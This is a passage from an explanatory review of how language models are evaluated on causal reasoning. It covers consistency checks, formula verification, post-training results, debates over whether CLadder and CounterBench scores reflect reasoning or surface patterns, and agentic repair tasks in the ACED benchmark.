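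*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) also tests language models using two related quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that someone who had both the cause and the outcome would not have had the outcome without the cause. In the first noise model it is 20%, because four in five of the treated patients who recovered would have recovered without treatment. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that someone who had neither the cause nor the outcome would have had the outcome if the cause had been present. In the same model it is one in six.

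Suppose X affects Y only through C, and no cause in the chain ever prevents its effect. The PNS from X to Y is then the PNS from X to C multiplied by the PNS from C to Y. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.40, and a model asked directly about X and Y should also arrive at 0.40. Maasch and colleagues call an answer valid if it is close to the truth, and consistent if it agrees with the model's answer by another route. Here the test of validity applies to the product:

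| Type of reasoner | Product of the two parts | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and consistent | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Valid but inconsistent | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Invalid but consistent | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Invalid and inconsistent | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.80 |

To try this out, Maasch and colleagues adapted a word problem from *Does Reasoning Emerge?* about a party where each guest is happy if they get enough sweets or if certain other guests are happy. They gave a model many distributions of sweets and asked whether a particular guest was happy. They then asked again, telling the model to suppose that an earlier guest was happy (or unhappy) regardless of how many sweets that guest got. A program calculated the PNS from the yes-or-no answers, so the models didn't need to use the formula. The researchers counted a model as valid or consistent on a quantity if at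 least 90% of its 1,000 estimates were within 10% of the target.

Of the seven models, only OpenAI's o1 was both valid and consistent. None of the others produced any estimate within 10% of the true effect of the first guest on the last. GPT-4o came closest when the prompt included two worked examples. Multiplying its estimates for parts of the chain mostly gave the right result, but its direct estimate for the whole chain was wrong, so a test with only short chains might have rated it highly. Its written reasoning sometimes left out a stated cause or stopped partway along the chain.

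This was a single toy problem, and o1 had already solved it by 2025, so it is unlikely to distinguish between the best current models. The method could still be useful on harder problems. It compares a model's answers with each other and needs no answer key, so an overseer could ask about a real factory or hospital where nobody knows the true effects. Disagreement between routes would expose an error, but the method would miss cases where both routes lead to the same wrong answer.

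### Whether a formula follows from the graph

The formula a model writes down before calculating is often the most informative part of its answer. A formula can be correct without matching the answer key, just as a valid adjustment set can differ from the one listed. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoVerifier, a program that checks whether one formula can be turned into another using the rules of probability and Pearl's do-calculus.

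The three rules of do-calculus allow someone to add or remove an observation, to replace an intervention with an observation (or the reverse), and to add or remove an intervention. Each rule applies only if a particular d-separation holds after certain arrows are deleted from the graph.

In the version of the clinic example where blood pressure, Z, is a confounder, P(Y | do(X), Z) equals P(Y | X, Z), so a checker should accept either expression. Replacing do(X) with an observation of X requires the same d-separation test as the backdoor criterion, and Z passes that test.

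DoVerifier applies every permitted rule to the model's formula, then to each result, until it reaches the reference formula or a step limit. He et al. first tested it on over 10,000 pairs of equivalent formulas, and it recognised every pair as equivalent. But they had created the pairs by applying the same rules, so this mainly shows that the program works as intended.

They then checked formulas that four small models wrote for CLadder questions. The table gives the percentage of formulas that each method accepted. The last column shows the results after DoVerifier flagged possible problems, such as adjusting for a mediator, and the model tried once more.

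| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% | 87% |

For Mistral 7B, exact matching missed more than a third of the correct formulas. Using another language model as the judge was also unreliable. At least 22% of the formulas from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched the key exactly, and so were correct, but GPT-4o rejected them. The gains after feedback are harder to interpret because, as He et al. note, some of the improvement may come simply from asking again.

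A model can write the right formula and still get the wrong answer. In Clarke and colleagues' tests with a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered only 55.7% of CLadder questions correctly. The comparison with 90% is rough because the prompts and question sets differed, but a gap this large suggests that small models often fail after choosing a formula. The large share of inference errors on CounterBench is consistent with this.

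DoVerifier can also accept a wrong formula, because the graph it uses may come from the model's own answer, and a valid derivation from a wrong graph would still pass. The feedback step doesn't use the original question either, so it can lead a model to a formula that is valid under the graph but answers a different question.

### Training on synthetic causal systems

A program that generates causal questions with answers can also generate training material. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) generated random graphs with ten variables, gave each variable a rule, and produced questions about seven quantities, including the average treatment effect, natural direct and indirect effects, and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. They then trained an open 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on CaLM, the benchmark introduced in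 *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024).

The untrained model scored 27.2%. A short first round of training on worked solutions raised this to 51.0%, and Chen, Chen and Lu then compared several ways to continue training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct solutions, reached 70.2%. Two methods that train the model on fixed sets of good and bad solutions reached 52.4% and 57.4%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for correct final answers, worked best, with its two versions reaching 92.1% and 93.5%. OpenAI's much more capable o3 scored 55.4% without special training.

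Some of the gap between the trained model and o3 probably reflects familiarity with the benchmark's conventions. The training questions are constructed the same way as CaLM's, and answers must match exactly, including a number to four decimal places. In one published example, appearance is "high" with probability 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, for cases with low congestion, high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high. The answer should be no, because the probability would have fallen, but the answer key has "yes" and 0.3847, which is the size of the fall.

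Training on such examples can teach a model to give the expected answer, while a model that reasons correctly from the wording would be marked wrong. The example concerns the effect of treatment on the treated, where o3 scored 30%, compared with 84% on average treatment effects, although both effects are calculated there by subtracting the same two numbers. The short first round of training also raised the score on the probability of necessity from 1.4% to 78.8%. This increase seems more likely to come from learning the required format and definitions than from learning to reason.

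The trained models did more than memorise phrasing, however. Chen, Chen and Lu altered CaLM questions in five ways:

| Test | After first round | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning (mean of two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CaLM questions | 51% | 70% | 93% |
| Reworded questions | 47% | 62% | 86% |
| Instruction naming the quantity removed | 34% | 40% | 90% |
| Only questions that require adjusting for a confounder | 39% | 54% | 84% |
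| Two irrelevant facts added | 50% | 66% | 90% |
| Two necessary facts removed | 52% | 54% | 82% |

When a question no longer named the quantity to calculate, the supervised model lost 30 points, while the models trained with reinforcement learning lost about three. The reinforcement-learning models had learned to recognise which calculation a question required, which is closer to what a doctor or manager would need. In the last test, the right response was to report that the information was insufficient. The prompt explicitly allowed this response, so the test does not show whether the models would abstain without being told they could.

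All six tests use the same basic kind of question, so they show transfer to new wording and content but not to a different causal task. Scores on three mathematics tests hardly changed, so the training neither harmed nor improved general mathematical ability.

In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one of Pearl's rungs and tested them on another. Each problem supplied the complete graph and all its probabilities, so the rungs differed only in the calculation required. Association was harder than intervention in this setting, because a model has to trace an observation back to its possible causes, whereas an intervention fixes a value and the model only has to work out the consequences.

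For the two larger models, reinforcement learning on one rung transferred to the others better than supervised fine-tuning did. The gap in performance between the rung a model had trained on and the others generally narrowed as models grew. The comparison gives reinforcement learning some advantage, because the supervised models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model did better when it reasoned step by step with no further training than it did after supervised training to answer directly.

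When Lu and colleagues both trained and tested models on counterfactual questions, reinforcement learning did no better than supervised fine-tuning at any model size. It also failed with the smallest model on every rung. Before training, that model's step-by-step probability calculations rarely succeeded, and after training it stated an answer without attempting them. The larger models kept writing out the steps and made fewer mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation.

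## Telling reasoning from recall and surface patterns

A model can answer causal questions correctly without reasoning about causes. It may have seen the answers in training, or learned that questions worded in a certain way usually have the answer "yes". Researchers disagree about how much of the recent progress comes from recall and wording patterns like these. They disagree most about CLadder, where scores have risen from near chance to above 90%.

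### The causal parrots hypothesis

A language model trained on text has only observational data, which alone do not determine what an intervention would do. Pearl's hierarchy therefore seems to rule out a model that answers questions about interventions. But text also contains causal claims, which Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and colleagues describe as a loophole in *Causal Parrots*.

Countries where people eat more chocolate also have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. It is impossible to tell from figures on chocolate and prizes alone whether eating more chocolate would lead to more prizes. But someone who has read that wealth explains the correlation can answer that question without looking at any figures.

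Zečević and colleagues call the process that generates text about causal facts a "meta" structural causal model, because its observational data contain the answers to interventional questions about another model. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if its training text contained the fact and repeating that fact reduced its training error. They call such a model a causal parrot. It repeats true and false claims alike, which would explain why language models are right about some causes and wrong about others.

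Proving this would require tracing the facts back to the training data, which Zečević and colleagues consider close to impossible, so they tested what models could answer. They gave models chains such as "A causes B and B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 questions correctly and GPT-4 answered all 20. When the causes had invented names ("Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg"), GPT-3 got none of six right and GPT-4 got all six.

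GPT-4's result counts against the strict form of the conjecture, since encyclopedias contain no facts about Quab. Defenders could reply that the training text contained the general rule that causes form chains, but this would give up most of the original claim, because applying a general rule to unfamiliar names is a simple kind of reasoning. For the chains of letters, Zečević and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training. An earlier version of their paper was online before OpenAI trained GPT-4, and they had sent the questions to OpenAI through its API.

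Recall cannot explain everything models now do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a general-purpose OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and no training text contained that solution. For a benchmark, it is more useful to ask whether a particular score required reasoning.

### Remembered facts and remembered questions

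A high score has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts that a different change to the test would lower it:

| Explanation | Change that should lower the score |
|---|---|
| The model remembers facts about the subject | Contradict common sense, or use invented names |
| The model remembers the test questions | Write new questions |
| The model has learned patterns from the program that writes the questions | Use a different program |
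| The model reasons from the information given | Delete information that the answer depends on |

Models may answer questions in older tests from memory. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised all or much of the Tübingen collection of cause-effect pairs.

The first two explanations fail on CLadder for at least one recent model. Clarke and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, with medium reasoning, on 9,866 newly generated questions and on the four CLadder sets published in 2023. It scored 94.7% on the new questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the published sets, so the chance to memorise the published sets gave it no visible advantage. One published set uses nonsense words and another has causes that defy common sense. GPT-5.5 did as well on those as on the rest,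 so it wasn't relying on remembered facts about the world.

### A random forest takes the test

To test how well a model could do using only the program's own patterns, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its inputs were features such as the question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether words like "increase" or "instead of" appeared. They included no causal graph or variable names. After training on nine tenths of the questions, the forest answered 86.8% of the remaining tenth correctly, averaged over ten such splits.

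GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% without reasoning. None of the models that Clarke and colleagues tested this way matched the forest, but only the forest was trained on the questions as part of the experiment.

The forest does so well because many questions have a simple solution. A typical question about an average treatment effect states the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then with it, and asks whether treatment would increase or decrease the outcome. The answer is "yes" if the second number is larger and the question says "increase", or if it is smaller and the question says "decrease". Some of these questions contain seven probabilities, but the first two nearly always determine the answer. Comparing two numbers works about as well for questions about the effect of treatment on the treated.

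Collider bias questions are easier still. The program answers "no" whenever a question asks whether one variable affects the other, and "yes" whenever it asks whether one does not affect the other. The question also states a correlation, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

However, some of the regularities that Clarke and colleagues list are not shortcuts. In some questions the whole graph is X → V ← Y, so X doesn't affect Y, whatever the probabilities are. Anyone who notices this is reading the graph correctly. Comparing two probabilities is also the right method when the treatment is unconfounded. The forest cannot determine when the comparison is valid, but a "yes" or "no" answer doesn't show whether a language model can.

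Breaking the scores down by type of question is more informative than the average:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Marginal probability | 93.8% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
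| Explaining away | 92.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| Backdoor adjustment (74 questions) | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that models most likely score high on CLadder because they have learned its surface patterns. The results on deterministic counterfactuals, in the last row, are hard to reconcile with that. The forest was at chance on these questions, as was a second forest given a numerical summary of the whole text (51.7%), but GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.0% of them right. GPT-5.5 could have learned some pattern that neither forest could detect, but nobody has identified one.

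The highest-scoring models' results support the same conclusion. A model that had learned the program's patterns should have learned the collider bias rule, which is the simplest. Yet with reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 58.6% on these questions and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7%. On the effect of treatment on the treated, all three models that used reasoning scored between 88.3% and 88.6%, about ten points below the score from a crude comparison of two numbers. Such similar scores suggest that the models differ from the answer key in the same systematic way, but only a question-by-question comparison could confirm this.

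Switching on reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's score by 24 points on deterministic counterfactuals but by only three on questions about average treatment effects. This is roughly what one would expect if the model was tracing consequences to answer the counterfactuals but could answer the treatment-effect questions with a comparison, a shortcut that takes little reasoning.

These counterfactuals are small, though. Lu and colleagues describe 1,422 of them, each with three or four variables and fixed rules. The models they trained on harder counterfactual problems did much better on a sample of these than on the harder ones. GPT-5.5's 94% is therefore good evidence that it can follow short chains of consequences, but weak evidence about larger problems.

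### What happens when part of the question is missing

Clarke and colleagues also deleted the background and the description of the causal graph. Without the graph, the effect of a treatment generally cannot be identified, as the clinic's table showed. But the overall scores of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

A competent reader could give the expected answer to many questions without seeing the causal graph. Suppose 72% of untreated patients and 58% of treated patients recover, and the question is whether treatment would increase recovery. If nothing affects both treatment and recovery, the correct formula compares those two numbers. A reader without the graph would compare them anyway, because the question gives no other numbers. A question about a confounded treatment has to include others, such as the recovery rates at each level of blood pressure and the share of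 patients at each level, and the reader could infer the adjustment formula from those. Strictly, a reader without the graph should decline to answer, but CLadder accepts only "yes" or "no".

A model can also do much worse on one type of question with little effect on its overall score. Deterministic counterfactuals make up 960 of the 9,866 questions, so a fall from 94% to 50% on those alone would lower the overall score by only 4.3 points.

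In a harsher test, Clarke and colleagues deleted the first stated probability, the second, or all of them. They expected scores to fall to 50% because nobody could calculate the answer any longer, but the models scored 11 to 21 points above that.

But 50% is too low a benchmark for guessing. Suppose the question is whether treatment increases recovery, and we know that 90% of treated patients recover but not how many untreated patients do. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for the untreated, their rate has a 90% chance of being lower, so "yes" is a good guess. If the stated rate were 50%, a guess would have only a 50% chance of being right. Averaged over all possible stated rates, the best guesser is right 75% of the time without having learned anything about CLadder. CLadder's probabilities are not spread so evenly, so 75% is only a rough guide.

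This cannot explain above-chance scores when every probability is missing. However, some of the ten query types don't need probabilities. These are collider bias, backdoor adjustment and deterministic counterfactuals, which together make up 15% of the questions. If a model kept answering 90% of these correctly and guessed the rest, it would still finish about six points above chance. The rest of the above-chance score may well come from patterns in the wording. The test would have to offer "cannot tell" as an answer to separate a sensible guess from a learned pattern.

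The most damaging result is that removing one unimportant token from a question can greatly change GPT-5.2's accuracy, which would not happen if the model used a sound method of calculation. Clarke and colleagues asked it questions about marginal probabilities 100 times each, then removed one token and asked again. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" cut its accuracy on one question from 100% to about 0%. On an almost identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, but removing any one of several unimportant tokens raised that to nearly 100%.

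These runs apparently used GPT-5.2 without reasoning. On marginal questions, it scored 74.9% without reasoning and 99.1% with it. The fragility may therefore occur only when a model answers without reasoning. Repeating the test with reasoning would show whether the fragility goes away.

### Whether models have seen CLadder

Models have plausibly seen CLadder in training. Clarke and colleagues count more than 380 citations of it and a growing number of public copies of its data. They also cite an observation in CausalARC that o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked to.

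Scores on CLadder have risen steadily with each generation of models, but this doesn't establish whether the gains come from better reasoning or from recall. Release date is a confounder, because newer models are more capable and the benchmark is also more likely to be in their training data.

Clarke and colleagues therefore tested the effect of exposure by fine-tuning four open models on CLadder's published questions. The models had probably not seen CLadder, and they scored between 52.1% and 63.9% before fine-tuning. With 2,000 examples, all four exceeded 80% on the new questions, and with 16,000, all four exceeded 94%. They improved at about the same rate despite ranging from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, as one would expect if they were learning something simple.

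The experiment shows that exposure is enough to produce a high score, but not that it produced the commercial models' scores, which could have another cause. If exposure had affected the commercial models as it affected the fine-tuned ones, the two groups should show the same patterns on other tests. Clarke and colleagues checked one other test, the independently built CounterBench.

### CounterBench at 50% and at 84%

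Every commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tested on CounterBench scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%. Clarke and colleagues take these results as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over to a similar test.

Other results on the same benchmark are very different. GPT-4o, which scored 52.2% here, had reached 75.8% with the CausalCoT prompt when Chen, Singh and colleagues introduced CounterBench. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, report these scores for six recent models:

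| Model | CounterBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 76.7% |

GPT-5.5 cannot both be guessing and be right five times out of six, so the two set-ups must differ in some way. Clarke and colleagues' prompt asked for a one-word answer, which would handicap a model that doesn't reason first. But GPT-5.5 with reasoning can work through a problem before answering.

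The better explanation may be CounterBench's convention that an effect can't happen without its stated cause. Take a short question in the same style:

> X causes V1. V1 causes Y. Would Y occur if not X instead of X?

The expected answer is "no", but at least two sets of rules fit the text:

- V1 occurs exactly when X does, and Y exactly when V1 does. Without X there is no V1 and no Y, so the answer is "no".
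- V1 occurs if X does or if some unmentioned cause U is present, and Y occurs exactly when V1 does. Since X occurred, V1 would have occurred with or without U, so the facts reveal nothing about U. Without X, Y would occur if U is present and not otherwise.

Ordinary usage favours the second reading, since smoking causes lung cancer and people who have never smoked also get it.

In a second question, either X or W is enough to cause Y, and W occurred. Y would still occur without X under both readings, so the answer is "yes". A model that adopts the second reading and answers "yes" whenever Y remains possible will say "yes" to both questions and get one right. A model that answers "yes" only when Y is certain would get both right. Half the answers on CounterBench are "yes", so a model of any ability could score 50% by answering "yes" whenever Y remains possible. This would explain why GPT-3.5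 and GPT-5.6 Sol got almost the same score, but it remains a guess until someone counts how often each model said "yes".

CLadder's questions rule out unmentioned causes by first asking the model to imagine a self-contained hypothetical world, a phrase that Yang and colleagues mention. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals. An easy way to test the explanation would be to tell the model in CounterBench's questions that nothing happens without one of its stated causes.

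The four open models scored about 50% on CounterBench before fine-tuning and between 59.2% and 71.5% after fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions, so what they learned was not entirely specific to CLadder. They may have learned some skill at tracing consequences, or just the convention that an effect disappears with its cause. Either way, if similar exposure explained the commercial models' CLadder scores, one would expect those models to beat chance on CounterBench under the same prompt, and they did not.

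Clarke and colleagues also report that their random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, well above every language model they tested. This is puzzling because CounterBench consists entirely of counterfactuals with fixed rules, the only type of CLadder question on which the forest did no better than chance. One possible explanation is that the forest's features include the presence of "or", which may signal a second cause that keeps the effect in place. A score of 79% from surface features means that CounterBench also has surface patterns that predict the answers, so Wang and colleagues' scores of 77% to 86% are no more conclusive as evidence of reasoning than a score of 87% on CLadder.

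### Misleading information

A model that compares the first two probabilities in a question will fail if someone puts an irrelevant probability first. Xu and Fu (2026), in *NoisyCausal*, built 10,617 questions to test for weaknesses of this kind. Each starts from a causal graph with three to seven variables and a story about, say, infection, medicine and recovery. A program then adds one or more of six kinds of noise. Accuracy with one kind at a time was:

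| Kind of noise | GPT-4 | Xu and Fu's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 80.7% |
| Changed values | 60.4% | 77.3% |
| Hidden values | 59.8% | 76.2% |
| Irrelevant variables, such as drinking tea | 56.3% | 74.6% |
| Hidden confounders | 54.0% | 73.5% |
| Values of a cause and its effect swapped | 50.1% | 71.8% |
| Altered question | 48.5% | 69.9% |

In Xu and Fu's method, a language model first extracts the variables and builds a graph, then answers with the graph available. Accuracy fell to 65.3% without the graph and to 60.9% with a randomly rewired graph. Since accuracy was lower with a wrong graph than with no graph, the model must have been using the graph.

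Adding irrelevant variables is the cleanest of these tests because it leaves the correct answer unchanged, while several of the others can change it. Xu and Fu take their reference answers from the original causal model even where the altered text contradicts it, so a language model that follows the text can be marked wrong. If a needed value is hidden, the best answer may be that there isn't enough information.

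Even the noise-free example in the paper has a problem. In it, infected people have a 40% chance of recovery, 70% of them take medicine, and the question is how likely an infected person who takes medicine is to recover. The prompt leaves out the 40% and suggests 90%. But if these are ordinary conditional probabilities, the figure cannot be higher than 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%, because otherwise more than 40% of infected people would recover.

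The models in these tests are also several years old. Xu and Fu present the method's score of 82.3% on CLadder, compared with 62.0% for GPT-4, as evidence that the method generalises. The random forest scored higher than both, although on a different set of CLadder questions.

### Simple baselines and private questions

Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing a language model with a simpler model trained on the same public data. This comparison takes few resources, but the simpler model can only find patterns it can represent.

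Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, tested whether simple classifiers could predict the correct answers on 19 benchmarks. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. The researchers trained the classifiers on the words and word pairs in each question, or on measures such as readability, and scored them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On 9 of the benchmarks, the best classifier scored above 0.2, their threshold for detectable agreement.

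Clarke and colleagues reported that CLadder was among the benchmarks least vulnerable to this method, which counts words and word pairs. Yet their forest's 86.8% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74. The two findings are compatible because these counts cannot express that the first probability is larger than the second, so researchers who relied on them would have missed CLadder's vulnerability.

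Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did modestly better on the questions that the classifiers answered correctly. The models may have used the same cues as the classifiers, or those questions may simply be easier. Making the same comparison with Clarke and colleagues' forest would test their conclusion more directly than deleting parts of the question. If GPT-5.5 relies on the same patterns as the forest, its errors should be concentrated on the questions the forest gets wrong, but the scores by question type show little sign of that.

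Clarke and colleagues also propose keeping the question-writing program private, so that no model can learn its patterns. They note that organisers of competitions in statistical causal inference have done this with some success. Secrecy is hard to maintain with commercial models, because researchers have to send the company their questions to test its model. Zečević and colleagues came to suspect that OpenAI had trained on questions they sent this way. A private program is therefore most trustworthy the first time someone uses it.

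Researchers can also test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) proposes a check called double counterfactual consistency, which requires the answers to respect a hypothetical intervention and remain coherent in the situation it creates. The paper also describes RE-IMAGINE, which rewrites existing questions into counterfactual variants to separate reasoning from memorisation. This rewriting probably removes patterns tied to one form of a question, but the rewriting program may introduce patterns of its own.

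### Four criteria for a causal benchmark

Yang and colleagues reviewed 39 datasets and tasks, then proposed four criteria for a good causal benchmark. They consider these desirable, but not all strictly necessary.

- It should be causal rather than correlative, with questions about interventions or counterfactuals.
- It should be open-ended, with no fixed list of answers to choose from.
- It should be scalable, so that researchers can add variables and see how performance changes.
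- Its answers should be non-retrievable, which usually means a fictional or uninformative setting.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues called CLadder perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark available. Its version with nonsense words meets the first and last criteria but fails the second, which allows the forest to do well. If the questions asked for the size of the effect, comparing two numbers would no longer be enough when the treatment is confounded. But even a benchmark that met all four criteria could contain patterns left by the program that generated its questions. A fifth criterion, that simple models trained on the questions do badly, would address this directly.

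Wang and colleagues used more open-ended questions. Their WhatIfBench has 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, and models answer in free text. GPT-5.4 grades each answer in two ways. It turns the answer into a graph of claims and checks whether the text supports each causal link, and it scores the answer against requirements written for that question, such as staying faithful to the premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6%, and merely restating the question scored 6%.

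A model would struggle to find a shortcut on such a test, but the grading has a weakness. Wang and colleagues explain that the check on causal links measures whether an answer supports its own claims and does not fully judge whether they are true. A coherent story about a world without smartphones can therefore score well on that half of the grading even if it is wrong. The six models' ranking on WhatIfBench also closely matched their ranking on a general index of AI capability (a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.37 for CounterBench). Six models are too few to support much, but this pattern would be expected if WhatIfBench mostly rewards broad knowledge and clear explanation.

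## Choosing experiments and interventions

In the evaluations described so far, each question supplied the evidence as a graph, a table or a story, and the model only had to answer. A doctor or engineer who wants to fix a problem has to decide what to test, pay for each test, interpret noisy results and recommend an action that someone will carry out.

Chance alone can make a useless treatment seem to have an effect. Suppose 60% of patients recover with or without a treatment, and a hospital compares 400 treated patients with 400 untreated ones. The two recovery rates will differ by four percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. A hospital that tests 15 useless treatments this way should expect about four such gaps, and has to decide which results are worth testing again.

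To test how well a language model chooses experiments and interventions, researchers run it as an agent that acts, sees the result and acts again. The agent experiments on a hidden structural causal model, and the researchers then apply its recommendation to that causal model. Because they know the causal model, they can compute what any action would do, including actions the agent never tried.

### A greenhouse to repair

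*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) introduces two suites of such tests. In the repair suite, the agent has to find out why a system's output has fallen and recommend a fix. Each system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a clinical ward, has about 25 controls to set and 26 signals to measure. Controls that act on the cause of the loss are called levers. The others relieve a symptom, do harm or do nothing.

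In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, although the best rate is 25.6. The low rate deprives the plants of a nutrient, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because of a hidden confounder. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help.

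The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, or analyse its data in Python. It has 15 experiments and 32 turns. Each turn shows only the latest result and the agent's own notes, so the agent has to keep track of what it has learned.

The score for a fix depends on a true objective that the agent never sees. If U(a) is the expected value of that objective under the settings a, U(∅) its value if nobody changes anything, and a* the best settings the researchers could find, the benefit of a recommendation is

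B(a) = max(0, [U(a) − U(∅)] / [U(a*) − U(∅)])

In the greenhouse, a typical unit yields about 690 grams per square metre per week now and about 1,040 with the best irrigation. A setting that raised the yield to 950 would have a benefit of 260 / 350, or 0.74. A fix needs a benefit of 0.9 to pass, or a yield of at least 1,005, so the agent must find roughly the right dose as well as the right control. A setting that lowered the yield to 600 would score zero, the same as doing nothing, so the score doesn't distinguish an agent that fails harmlessly from one that makes things worse.

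The agent must also name a signal that tracks the hidden cause, identify the misleading correlates, and state whether each lever raises or lowers the true objective. The average mark for these items must be at least 0.8, and a repair counts only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

### Nine ways to be misled

Each system has one of nine causal structures, chosen so that a fix based on correlations alone usually fails. The table gives the percentage of systems that three models fixed:

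| Structure | What is misleading | What works | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A confounded variable looks like the cause | Changing a setting further upstream | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| Selection | The records leave out some units | Comparing interventions instead | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | Moving the lever the other way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
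| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one setting affects it | Finding that setting and its dose | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Surrogate outcome | One control improves only the reported output | Ignoring that control | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too much is as bad as too little | Finding the dose in between | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Competing causes | Each of two causes explains part of the loss | Fixing both | 2 | 6 | 0 |
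| Synergy | Two controls work mainly in combination | Using them together | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treating only the right subgroup, and fixing a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The figures for Opus come from 60 systems per structure. Those for the GPT models come from three runs on six systems per structure, so 6% is one success in 18 attempts.

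GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its repairs accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models were below 4%. Astra's recommended fix worked in 53% of systems, so in about 10% of systems it found a working fix but gave a wrong or incomplete explanation.

No model reliably repaired systems with two independent causes. A likely explanation is that the agent corrects one cause, sees the output improve, and concludes that it has finished. If the two causes are equally large and their effects add up, this gives a benefit of only 0.5. Using two controls at once can't be the only difficulty, because the GPT models solved at least half of the synergy systems.

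The hidden subtype result is harder to interpret because those systems also have a second cause. Opus wrote exactly the right subgroup policy in three of its attempts but failed each time because it left the other cause uncorrected. The near-zero scores therefore don't show that models can't tailor a treatment to a subgroup.

### Where each investigation stopped

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues graded every experiment as if it had been the final recommendation, which let them trace how far each investigation got. The table shows the percentage of systems in which each model reached each stage in its first run:

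| Model | Tested a lever on its own | Tested in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | about 60 | 46 | 26 | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
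| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 43 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43 | 35 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35 | 31 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

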